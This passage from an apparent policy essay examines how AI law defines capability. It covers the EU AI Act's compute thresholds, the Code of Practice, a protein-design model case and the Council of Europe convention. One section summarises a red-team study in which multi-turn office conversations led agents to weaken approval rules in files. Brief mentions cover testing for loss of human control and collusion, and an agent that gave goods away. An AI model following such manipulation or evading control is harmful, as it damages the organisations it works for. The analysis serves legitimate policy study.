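Robots show this more clearly, because a language model cannot move anything without one. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a washing machine. For each task, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

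GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, but none got all the laundry into the machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Without the connection, every model would have scored zero. But the connection doesn't explain all 61 of Astra's successes, because the other models had the same robot and tasks and did worse. The practice notes are also outside the weights.

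In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave the same models different ways to control several robots, to test how much the type of connection matters. When the models sent movement commands directly to a simulated robot arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, depending on the model. They did far better when they could supervise a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. No model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor without such help.

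But the policy did even better alone. The language models helped only with tasks the policy could not do. Most of the improvement therefore still came from trained weights, but those of another network. A definition that covers only general-purpose models would miss a specialised controller like this one. A defence contractor at step (d) could install such a controller for its drones without changing the general-purpose model.

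Memory and feedback also affect capability. A Chinese press report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes an experiment that removed parts of a robot-control system one by one. Without information about how far each movement had missed, the success rate fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. Without a record of earlier actions, the system put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts is a very small sample, but one would expect this failure from an agent with no record of its last attempt.

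### Whether safety and capability belong to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. Whether an output does harm depends on who is using it and why, and the model usually has little information about either. For example, a fraudster's email may read exactly like an ordinary business message, with the harm in the link or attachment. A model that refused to write the message would have to refuse honest customers as well. They concluded that many defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters.

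For agents the argument is stronger, because an agent can do harm without producing any harmful text. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, describe an agent as a system

S = (M, H, E),

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment, such as a folder of company files. A model that cannot write to the files cannot damage them, whatever its training.

One study tested nine models on 157 simulated office conversations. Most began with harmless edits and later introduced a request that would leave a file in a dangerous state, for example by weakening an approval rule. An attack counted as successful only if the agent changed the file. In a minimal harness that could list, read and write files, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. The rate varied widely by model, from 20.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

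The effect of changing the harness depended on the model. In a version of Codex, the rate for GPT-5.3 was only 3.8%, but the agent also did less of the harmless work, so the low rate may partly reflect the agent doing less overall. In Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 24.4%, close to its original rate, and the Gemini model remained highly vulnerable in two other harnesses. A study by Gringras with a sample of 62,808, cited in Starace's paper on scaffolds, found that scaffolding had only small effects on measured safety once the question format was held constant. The evidence fits the claim that tests of the model alone cannot establish what an agent will be able to damage, because that depends on its access, but not the stronger claim that a model has no safety properties of its own.

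One reply is that the weights limit how much capability any scaffold can draw out. The Terminal-Bench table supports this, since no harness got DeepSeek V4 Pro above 10% and GPT-6 Astra never fell below 49%. Liu and Han also found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. They cite another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Gundlach and colleagues' finding points the other way, but they adjusted for price, and scaffolds affect cost more reliably than they affect accuracy.

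Some researchers also expect stronger models to need less scaffolding. Hu and colleagues found signs of this on a public leaderboard for software repair. The OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the later Claude 4 Sonnet. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports a similar difference on three benchmarks, where an optimised harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by an average of 17.8 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.3. GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve, since it started at 96.4% on one of the benchmarks. *Harness-Zero* also tests whether further training can transfer the harness's methods into the weights, so that an ability that began in the system becomes part of the model.

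*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the expectation and published the prediction before collecting the data. The experiment ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 28 points, more than it did for the two weaker ones. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points and the weakest Anthropic model has the largest gap of the three. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold's structure alone. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only six points.

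Hu and colleagues' other results help to reconcile these findings. On ProgramBench, which demands far more than repairing a fault, only the newest models could consistently benefit from the more elaborate harness. Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2023 that many enhancements worked only on sufficiently large models. Stronger models seem to need such enhancements less for tasks they can almost do already, but to benefit more from them on harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues think future models might build their own tools as needed, but that scaffolds are more likely to remain important or become more so.

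Even a model that could write all its own scaffolding would need someone to give it access. It cannot read the customer's contracts at step (b) until the firm connects them, and it cannot assign a task to a drone at step (d) without the contractor's interface. A law triggered by new access to data, software or equipment would cover the largest changes in these measurements without applying to every change of scaffolding, most of which make little difference.

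The remaining difficulty is that a developer testing a model before release can try only the scaffolds and connections that exist then, so the result is a lower bound on what the model may later do. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability considered dangerous. Nobody yet knows how wide the buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the gain from the same set of tools range from none to more than twentyfold, depending on the task.

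## Definitions that cover the trained model

A law that covers trained models has to identify them before anyone has built much with them. The EU AI Act does this with a general definition, a training compute threshold above which it presumes that a model is especially capable, and a power for the European Commission to add other models individually. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

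### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It mentions self-supervised training, where the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence, but models trained in other ways can also qualify.

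These are all properties of the model as its developer trained it. A model that could go into many products meets the last condition even if nobody has built any of those products yet, and connecting it to a database doesn't make it more general.

The Act does not define "significant generality". Under the rough guide in Recital 98, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (essentially its weights) and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned this into an indicator that a company can check. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

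Developers commonly estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with a billion weights, 10<sup>23</sup> operations corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 would pass. The European Commission chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure, though it accepts that the figure is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

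The draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>22</sup>, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples below 10<sup>23</sup> were unrepresentative, since universities and nonprofits had trained those models purely for research. Even the higher threshold covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, an article about the guidelines, reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it. The number must have grown since.

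The Commission added the condition about language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations only to transcribe speech passes the indicator but isn't general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model that fails the indicator can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

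The definition also has to specify when a developer has one model and when it has several, because developers keep training their models, compress them, and merge the weights of different versions. The European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and everything the same provider later does to the model as part of that lifecycle. A provider that fine-tunes its model every month therefore keeps one set of documents up to date. When a different company retrains the model, whether the result counts as a separate model depends on how much compute that company uses.

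### When a model reaches the market

A provider's duties begin when it places the model on the market. Supplying the model free of charge counts if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission lists many ways to place a model on the market, including a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own computers, and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. The developer in the test case therefore has a provider's duties from the day it publishes the weights.

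A developer that offers a model only through its own chatbot has still placed that model on the market. Otherwise, a company with a popular chatbot and no API could argue that it had never supplied a model to anyone. Some purely internal uses can also count as placing a model on the market.

The most complicated case is a model first supplied outside the EU. Suppose a developer in Canada supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into an accounting product and sells the product in France. The Commission considers that the model reaches the EU market with the product, and that the developer is the model's provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU, the software firm would be the provider instead, and would be responsible for a model it had not trained. Selling the system triggers the provider's duties, but those duties still concern the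 model.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in a stricter category, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which gives providers a fixed number to start from. A model with 100 billion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, while GPT-3's training used about 3% of the threshold.

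The guidelines set out what a provider should do:

1. Before the large training run starts, the provider estimates how much compute the model will take in total.
2. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup>, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and the method behind it. The notice can therefore arrive before the model exists.
3. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not belong among the most advanced. It can support this with benchmark results or forecasts. The European Commission strongly advises it to include any other relevant information, such as the model's expected use of tools.
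4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Until it accepts, the stricter duties apply.

A provider cannot keep a model out of the category by citing its safety measures. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce.

The result depends on which computation a provider has to count.

| Computation | Counts towards 10<sup>25</sup>? |
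|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later fine-tuning by the provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including examples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach this one | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
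| Experiments from which only the staff learn something | No |

Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria, in Prighter's online copy of *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the types of input and output. Later criteria cover the model's performance and how many people it reaches. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

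### What providers have to do

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems. It must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, but narrow restrictions to protect safety are acceptable. If the developer in the test case meets these conditions, it has no duty to prepare documentation for integrators, even though that duty is the part of Article 53 most directly concerned with integration. It must still publish basic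 information about how to use the model, including its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" to include a malfunction of the model that leads, even indirectly, to one of the harms in the Act's definition of the term for AI systems, such as a death. The malfunction might therefore occur in a product that the provider did not build.

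The rules on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

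The July 2026 amendment to the Act mostly concerned AI systems. At the end of that month, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations of training compute as the indicator for a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page that follows the amended text, still uses high-impact capabilities as the test for systemic risk. The numbers may change, however. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and ranked work on the systemic-risk criteria lower. If the Commission follows that order, compute will remain the main practical test for some time.

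### Tools and scaffolding in the model rules

Although the rules cover the model, they take tools into account at two points, one of which is designation. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the designation criteria, lists a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to" among them. The Commission adds in its published answers about AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating a model.

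That criterion is easiest to apply when the developer supplies the tools, as it does with a commercial assistant that can search the web and run code. With open weights, each integrator chooses which tools to connect. The Commission could perhaps consider the tools that people typically connect to the model, but a designation would still put the duties for every copy of the model on the developer, and none on the firm that had added the most dangerous tool.

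The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed guide to the evaluation that Article 55 requires. It applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the chapter's Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 require providers to bring out what a model can do in practice, including inside a larger system with tools or scaffolding. The tests must be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. Every provider must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Appendix 1.3 adds other things to look for, including a model's capacity to keep learning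 and the possibility that it will collude with other AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of large AI developers, summarises the standard in Appendix 3.2. The testers' methods must match both the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects customers to use it. Testers can vary things such as scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and the amount of computation at the time of use.

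Suppose a provider wants to know whether its model could help someone break into a company's network. A written exam on computer security would miss most of what the model could do as an agent. To meet the standard, the provider would need to give the model a command line and common security software, put it in a competent scaffold, and allow it many attempts. The provider might also fine-tune a copy of the model not to refuse, if it expected attackers to do the same.

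The model rules therefore cover tools by prediction. Let c(M, h) be the capability of model M in set-up h, where h includes the scaffolding, the tools and the computation available. A provider tests a set of set-ups, T, and records the best result:

c<sub>T</sub> = max c(M, h), for h in T.

As with any test before release, c<sub>T</sub> is only a lower bound, and the gap can keep widening as integrators build set-ups the provider did not think of.

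Predictions can also fail when the set-up is familiar but the environment changes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two experiments in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The loss was trivial, but it shows that a good result with one group of users may reveal little about the next. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular agent's design, tools and surroundings, so some risk management has to continue after deployment.

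The code partly addresses this by requiring providers to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to monitor the model after release using incident reports and user feedback. How well monitoring works depends on how the provider supplies the model. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can see the list of tools that the scaffolding sends with each request. If the weights are open, the provider has to rely on public information and on what integrators choose to report.

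The provider also makes most of the predictions itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without prescribing how developers should decide. For tools, it would help if a provider had to publish which set-ups it had tested and which it had considered but left out. An integrator could then check whether its product resembled any of the tested set-ups.

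### Why legislators cover the model

Despite this weakness, covering the model has practical advantages. Relatively few organisations can train one above the higher threshold, so a single office can get to know them all. A successful model may end up in thousands of products, and inspecting each product would take far more staff.

Another advantage is that the Commission can learn about a powerful model during training, because the developer can estimate the compute in advance. The developer can then correct faults before anyone depends on the product.

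Some faults are also easier to correct in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive passages from its training data. If the developer trains the model not to do this, every product that uses the new version benefits. Otherwise each integrator has to design a filter, and some will do it badly.

This last advantage is smaller for open weights. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. The defence contractor in the test case could keep using the old file for years.

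### Training compute as a measure of capability

The main objection to the thresholds is that training compute is a poor measure of capability. As methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a threshold that once covered only the best models gradually covers ordinary ones too. A smaller model with better training may also be more dangerous than an older one above the threshold. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission adjust the thresholds as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

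Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model acquires many of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. As the table shows, the EU's count leaves out the training of the large model. Using more computation when a model runs, or giving it tools, doesn't raise any of the totals either.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it creates only a presumption. A provider can contest it, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. But wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out. A company whose model is wrongly placed in the stricter category knows about the mistake and has a strong reason to contest it. If a dangerous model is left out, the Commission has to discover it first, and the provider has little reason to help. The threshold is therefore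 better for deciding which models to examine first than for showing that the others are safe.

American states have used compute in the same way, with a higher threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, combined the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It did not mention later fine-tuning, but it did count a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act that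 December brought it closer to California's. Neither law counts tools towards the threshold, so an integrator could add any number of them without bringing a smaller model into scope.

### A protein model outside the definition

The generality test creates a different gap, because a specialised model can be powerful without being general. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters what is known about a protein, such as part of its chain of amino acids, its shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to look for vaccines and treatments. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion weights are available only through the developer's API, which has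 safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and considered whether access to ESM3 could make each one easier. They thought it could for four, including design and weaponisation. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who doubt that today's biological models add much to the real risk, and they acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. The evidence of danger is therefore thin, but it is enough to justify asking whether the Act would at least oblige the developer to investigate.

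The answer depends on whether ESM3 is general-purpose. Developers can build it into many kinds of downstream software, and with more than a billion parameters it fits the rough guide in Recital 98. But Recital 99 lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs, and the guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion. ESM3 generates proteins, so it looks more like the models that the Commission expressly excludes, such as one trained only to simulate weather or physical systems.

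This result is rather odd because Annex XIII includes biological sequences in its list of input and output types. The drafters evidently had such models in mind. But Article 51 lets the Commission designate only *general-purpose* models, so the criterion that mentions biological sequences never applies to a model that fails the generality test.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to cover ESM3. That is a little too strong, because the Commission accepts that a model can, in exceptional cases, be general-purpose without meeting the indicator. The dispute is over whether predicting a protein's structure, labelling its function and designing a new one are "distinct tasks" or a single narrow job like transcribing speech. A biologist and a software engineer might well answer differently, and the Act gives no rule for choosing between their answers.

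The compute figure for the smallest version also looks wrong. Qureshi and colleagues say that this version was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and conclude that it easily passes the 10<sup>23</sup> mark. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need only about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a hundredth as many. The larger figure fits the version with 98 billion weights far better. If it belongs to that version, the model that anyone can download is also below the compute indicator, and removing the language condition would not be enough to bring it under the definition.

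They propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing text, which they consider easiest in the short term. It could also rewrite the guidelines to recognise models that perform many tasks within one field. Legislators could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though these would not address misuse inside the EU.

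The first three would still cover the trained model, so the ESM3 case is an argument against the generality test, not against covering models. The code of practice might reach specialised models indirectly. If an attacker could connect a language model to a protein model, the language model's provider might have to test the two together. The provider would then know more about the danger, but the protein model's developer would still have no duty under the model rules.

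### The test case under the model rules

Suppose first that the model in the test case took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and can generate text. It is a general-purpose model without systemic risk, and its developer's duties began when the developer published the weights, before step (a). If the model's licence meets the conditions for open-source models, the developer needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

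None of the four steps automatically changes that position. The software firm's chat page, document search and agent all contain the same model, with the same training compute. The firm does not become the provider of a model, because it has not trained one. If agents like the one at step (c) became common and powerful, the Commission could designate the model, partly because of the tools. But that decision would be about the developer, and could come long after the firm had connected its agent to customers' records.

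Now suppose training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer has the full duties from the start. It should have tested the model with document search, code and messaging before release, since any developer would expect these ordinary uses. Those tests would cover steps (b) and (c) in advance. If agents later turn out to be more capable than the tests suggested, the developer has to assess the risk again.

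Step (d) is the least predictable. The developer might have examined whether its model could interpret sensor data or plan the movements of several vehicles, but it could not have tested the contractor's interface, which did not yet exist. Even without a defence exclusion, the contractor would have no duties under the model rules, because it connected a model to drones but did not train one.

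## Definitions that cover the AI system through its lifecycle

Rules on AI systems cover work like the defence contractor's, since the connections between a model and its equipment are part of the system. The Council of Europe convention covers what people do with a system from design to retirement. The EU AI Act's rules on systems are more detailed, but most apply only to systems with particular purposes.

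### The convention's definition, phrase by phrase

The Council of Europe (2024) took the definition in Article 2 of the convention from the OECD. The office agent described earlier, which searched a company's contracts and wrote to three suppliers, illustrates how the definition applies to a model with tools.

The agent is a "machine-based system" because the model, the scaffolding and the email program all run on computers. The definition sets no limit on the number of parts, and the parts can come from different companies. The worker's request is the agent's "explicit" objective. The definition also covers "implicit" objectives, so a system can meet it even if nobody has written down what the system is for.

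The system must also infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs, which separates AI from ordinary software. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe contrasts AI systems with simpler programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that emails every supplier on the first of the month would fall outside the definition. Much of the agent's scaffolding is ordinary code too, but the agent as a whole meets the condition because the scaffolding works together with a model that infers from its input, which includes the tool list and contracts.

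The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The agent's letters are content, and its choice of suppliers is a decision. Finally, the definition requires that the outputs "may influence physical or virtual environments". Sending an email changes a virtual environment, and commanding a drone would change a physical one. Possible influence is enough, so a plain chat page probably meets this condition too, because people act on its answers.

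A chat product is therefore an AI system with or without tools. The definition includes the tools, but it has no higher category for systems with more powerful tools.

Article 2 adds in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness, so it sets no minimum for either. The definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act uses almost the same words but makes autonomy a condition by requiring a system to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a difference that hardly matters for agents.

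States may make the convention's definition more precise in their own law as long as they don't narrow it. The drafters intended a broad definition and relied on other articles to concentrate the duties where the risks are.

### Activities from design to retirement

According to the explanatory report, the drafters meant the convention's phrase "activities within the lifecycle" to include every stage, whoever carries out the work, provided that the work could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They did not intend "within" as a limit. They left the list of activities open because it depends on the technology and will change, but they gave eight examples, which the table matches to the test case.

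| Example activity | Who does it in the test case |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | The developer plans the model, and the software firm designs the chat page |
| Data collection and processing | The developer gathers training text, and the firm prepares the customer's documents for searching |
| Development, including building or fine-tuning a model | The developer trains the model, and the firm writes the scaffolding |
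| Testing, verification and validation | The developer tests the model, and the firm tests its product |
| Supply, or making the system available for use | The firm opens the chat page to customers |
| Deployment | The business customer connects the agent to its records |
| Operation and monitoring | The customer's employees use the agent, and the firm looks for faults |
| Retirement | The firm closes the product |

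The list includes building a model as part of developing a system. The developer's training work can therefore fall under the convention, which has no separate rules for models. The retirement stage is harder to apply to open weights, because the software firm can close its product but nobody can withdraw every copy of the weights that others have downloaded.

The list doesn't mention connecting a finished model to tools. The closest activity on it is development, for which the drafters give building and fine-tuning models as examples. But the list is not exhaustive, and the explanatory report adds that the activities may start again when a system or its intended use changes substantially. A firm that turns a document search tool into an agent would probably repeat design, testing and deployment.

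The explanatory report also states that the convention does not regulate AI technologies "as such". A weight file or a high benchmark score therefore has no legal significance on its own. The convention would cover a crude program that sorts asylum applications but could exclude one that plays chess better than any human. The drafters' examples of sensitive uses include welfare benefits, credit decisions, recruitment, policing, border control and targeted advertising.

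### What states have to do

Under Article 3(1), a state must apply the convention in full to its public authorities and those acting for them. The explanatory report defines public authorities to include any public body, from a national ministry to a town council, and private persons exercising official powers. It also extends the duty to companies working under contract for an authority and to public procurement. If a city hired the software firm to run an agent that handled housing applications, the state would have to apply the convention to the firm's work.

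For all other private activity, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. This duty is binding, but administrative or even voluntary measures can be enough to meet it without new legislation. A state may change its declaration about private actors at any time.

Article 16 matters most for tools. Each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures must account for a system's intended use and the severity and likelihood of harm. They must apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system's first use and whenever it is significantly modified.

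Repeated assessment allows the convention to respond to integration. The explanatory report describes the first assessment as only the start of a longer process, in which people should also watch for changes in the conditions where the system operates. Suppose a company introduces a chat page to answer employees' questions and later connects it to their personnel files. The stated purpose might stay the same, but the privacy risk would change, so the first assessment would be out of date.

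The state has considerable freedom in how it meets this duty. It can sort systems into risk categories in legislation or require companies to assess their own systems, and it may limit those assessments to certain kinds of system. Existing laws on data protection or discrimination may be enough. Non-binding guidance can also count as a measure.

Article 16 also requires each state to consider whether it needs to ban or suspend uses that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters regarded bans as suitable only for unacceptable risks, with a review procedure so that a state could lift a ban if the risk fell.

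The convention is more specific about remedies and safeguards for individuals. Under Article 14, for example, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed". But this part of the article applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each state works out what "significantly" and "substantially" mean. It would very probably cover an agent that recommends which tenants to evict, but would be unlikely to cover one that arranges meetings.

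The explanatory report's comments on Article 15 are also relevant to agents. A system that makes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights should have human oversight, including, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override. For an agent that sends official letters, an engineer could build such a limit into the email program. This would be more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, which the model might fail to follow.

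Each state must set up at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining. But the convention creates no court and sets no fines, and parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It permits no reservations except one for federal states. A state therefore can't opt out of Article 16, though it has so much discretion in applying the article that it might not need to.

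### Ratification and the EU's declaration

The convention enters into force after five signatories have agreed to be bound by it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, this was still the only ratification listed on the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

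The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. Fifteen signatories are member states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last necessary ratification. For example, if that ratification came on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

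When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private actors through the AI Act and that other EU laws may contribute.

For companies in the EU, the convention is likely to add few duties to their existing ones. The AI Act regulates some systems strictly and imposes few requirements on others, so the EU will apply the convention just as unevenly unless other laws fill the gaps. The EU can also change how the convention affects companies without amending the treaty. When it postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, it also delayed much of its implementation of the convention.

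The convention doesn't allow a party to use this freedom to reduce its existing human rights obligations. The declaration covers only private actors, so a public authority in the EU that uses an agent still comes under the first part of Article 3(1). Other countries may choose differently. Norway's declaration, for example, doesn't refer to any particular law.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

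The AI Act allows systems it classifies as "high-risk" to be supplied and used only under strict conditions. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, keep records of how it operates, make human oversight possible, and ensure that it is adequately accurate and secure. The Act bans a few practices altogether. It sets few duties for the remaining AI systems, apart from transparency rules such as those for chatbots.

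Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain both. The first covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, but only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second covers systems whose use is listed in Annex III.

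A system can be a safety component even if safety is not its purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives an example from the draft guidelines of a system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It may count as a safety component because a fault could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Under this part of the Act, classification therefore depends on what a system controls as well as what its provider says it is for.

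Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only certain uses within each area. For example, a system that awards a final exam grade would typically be high-risk, while one that gives pupils feedback as they learn generally would not.

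Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparatory work such as indexing and searching documents. A tool that drafts job descriptions from a recruiter's notes can qualify, but a tool that ranks applicants cannot, nor can any system that profiles people.

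Human approval does not change the classification either. Freshfields reports that the European Commission regards human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. A recruitment agent would remain high-risk even if a manager had to approve every rejection, although the manager's role might support an argument that the agent did only preparatory work.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose systems

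Classification under Annex III depends largely on intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends. Evidence of this purpose includes instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore classify a system before anyone uses it, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* points out.

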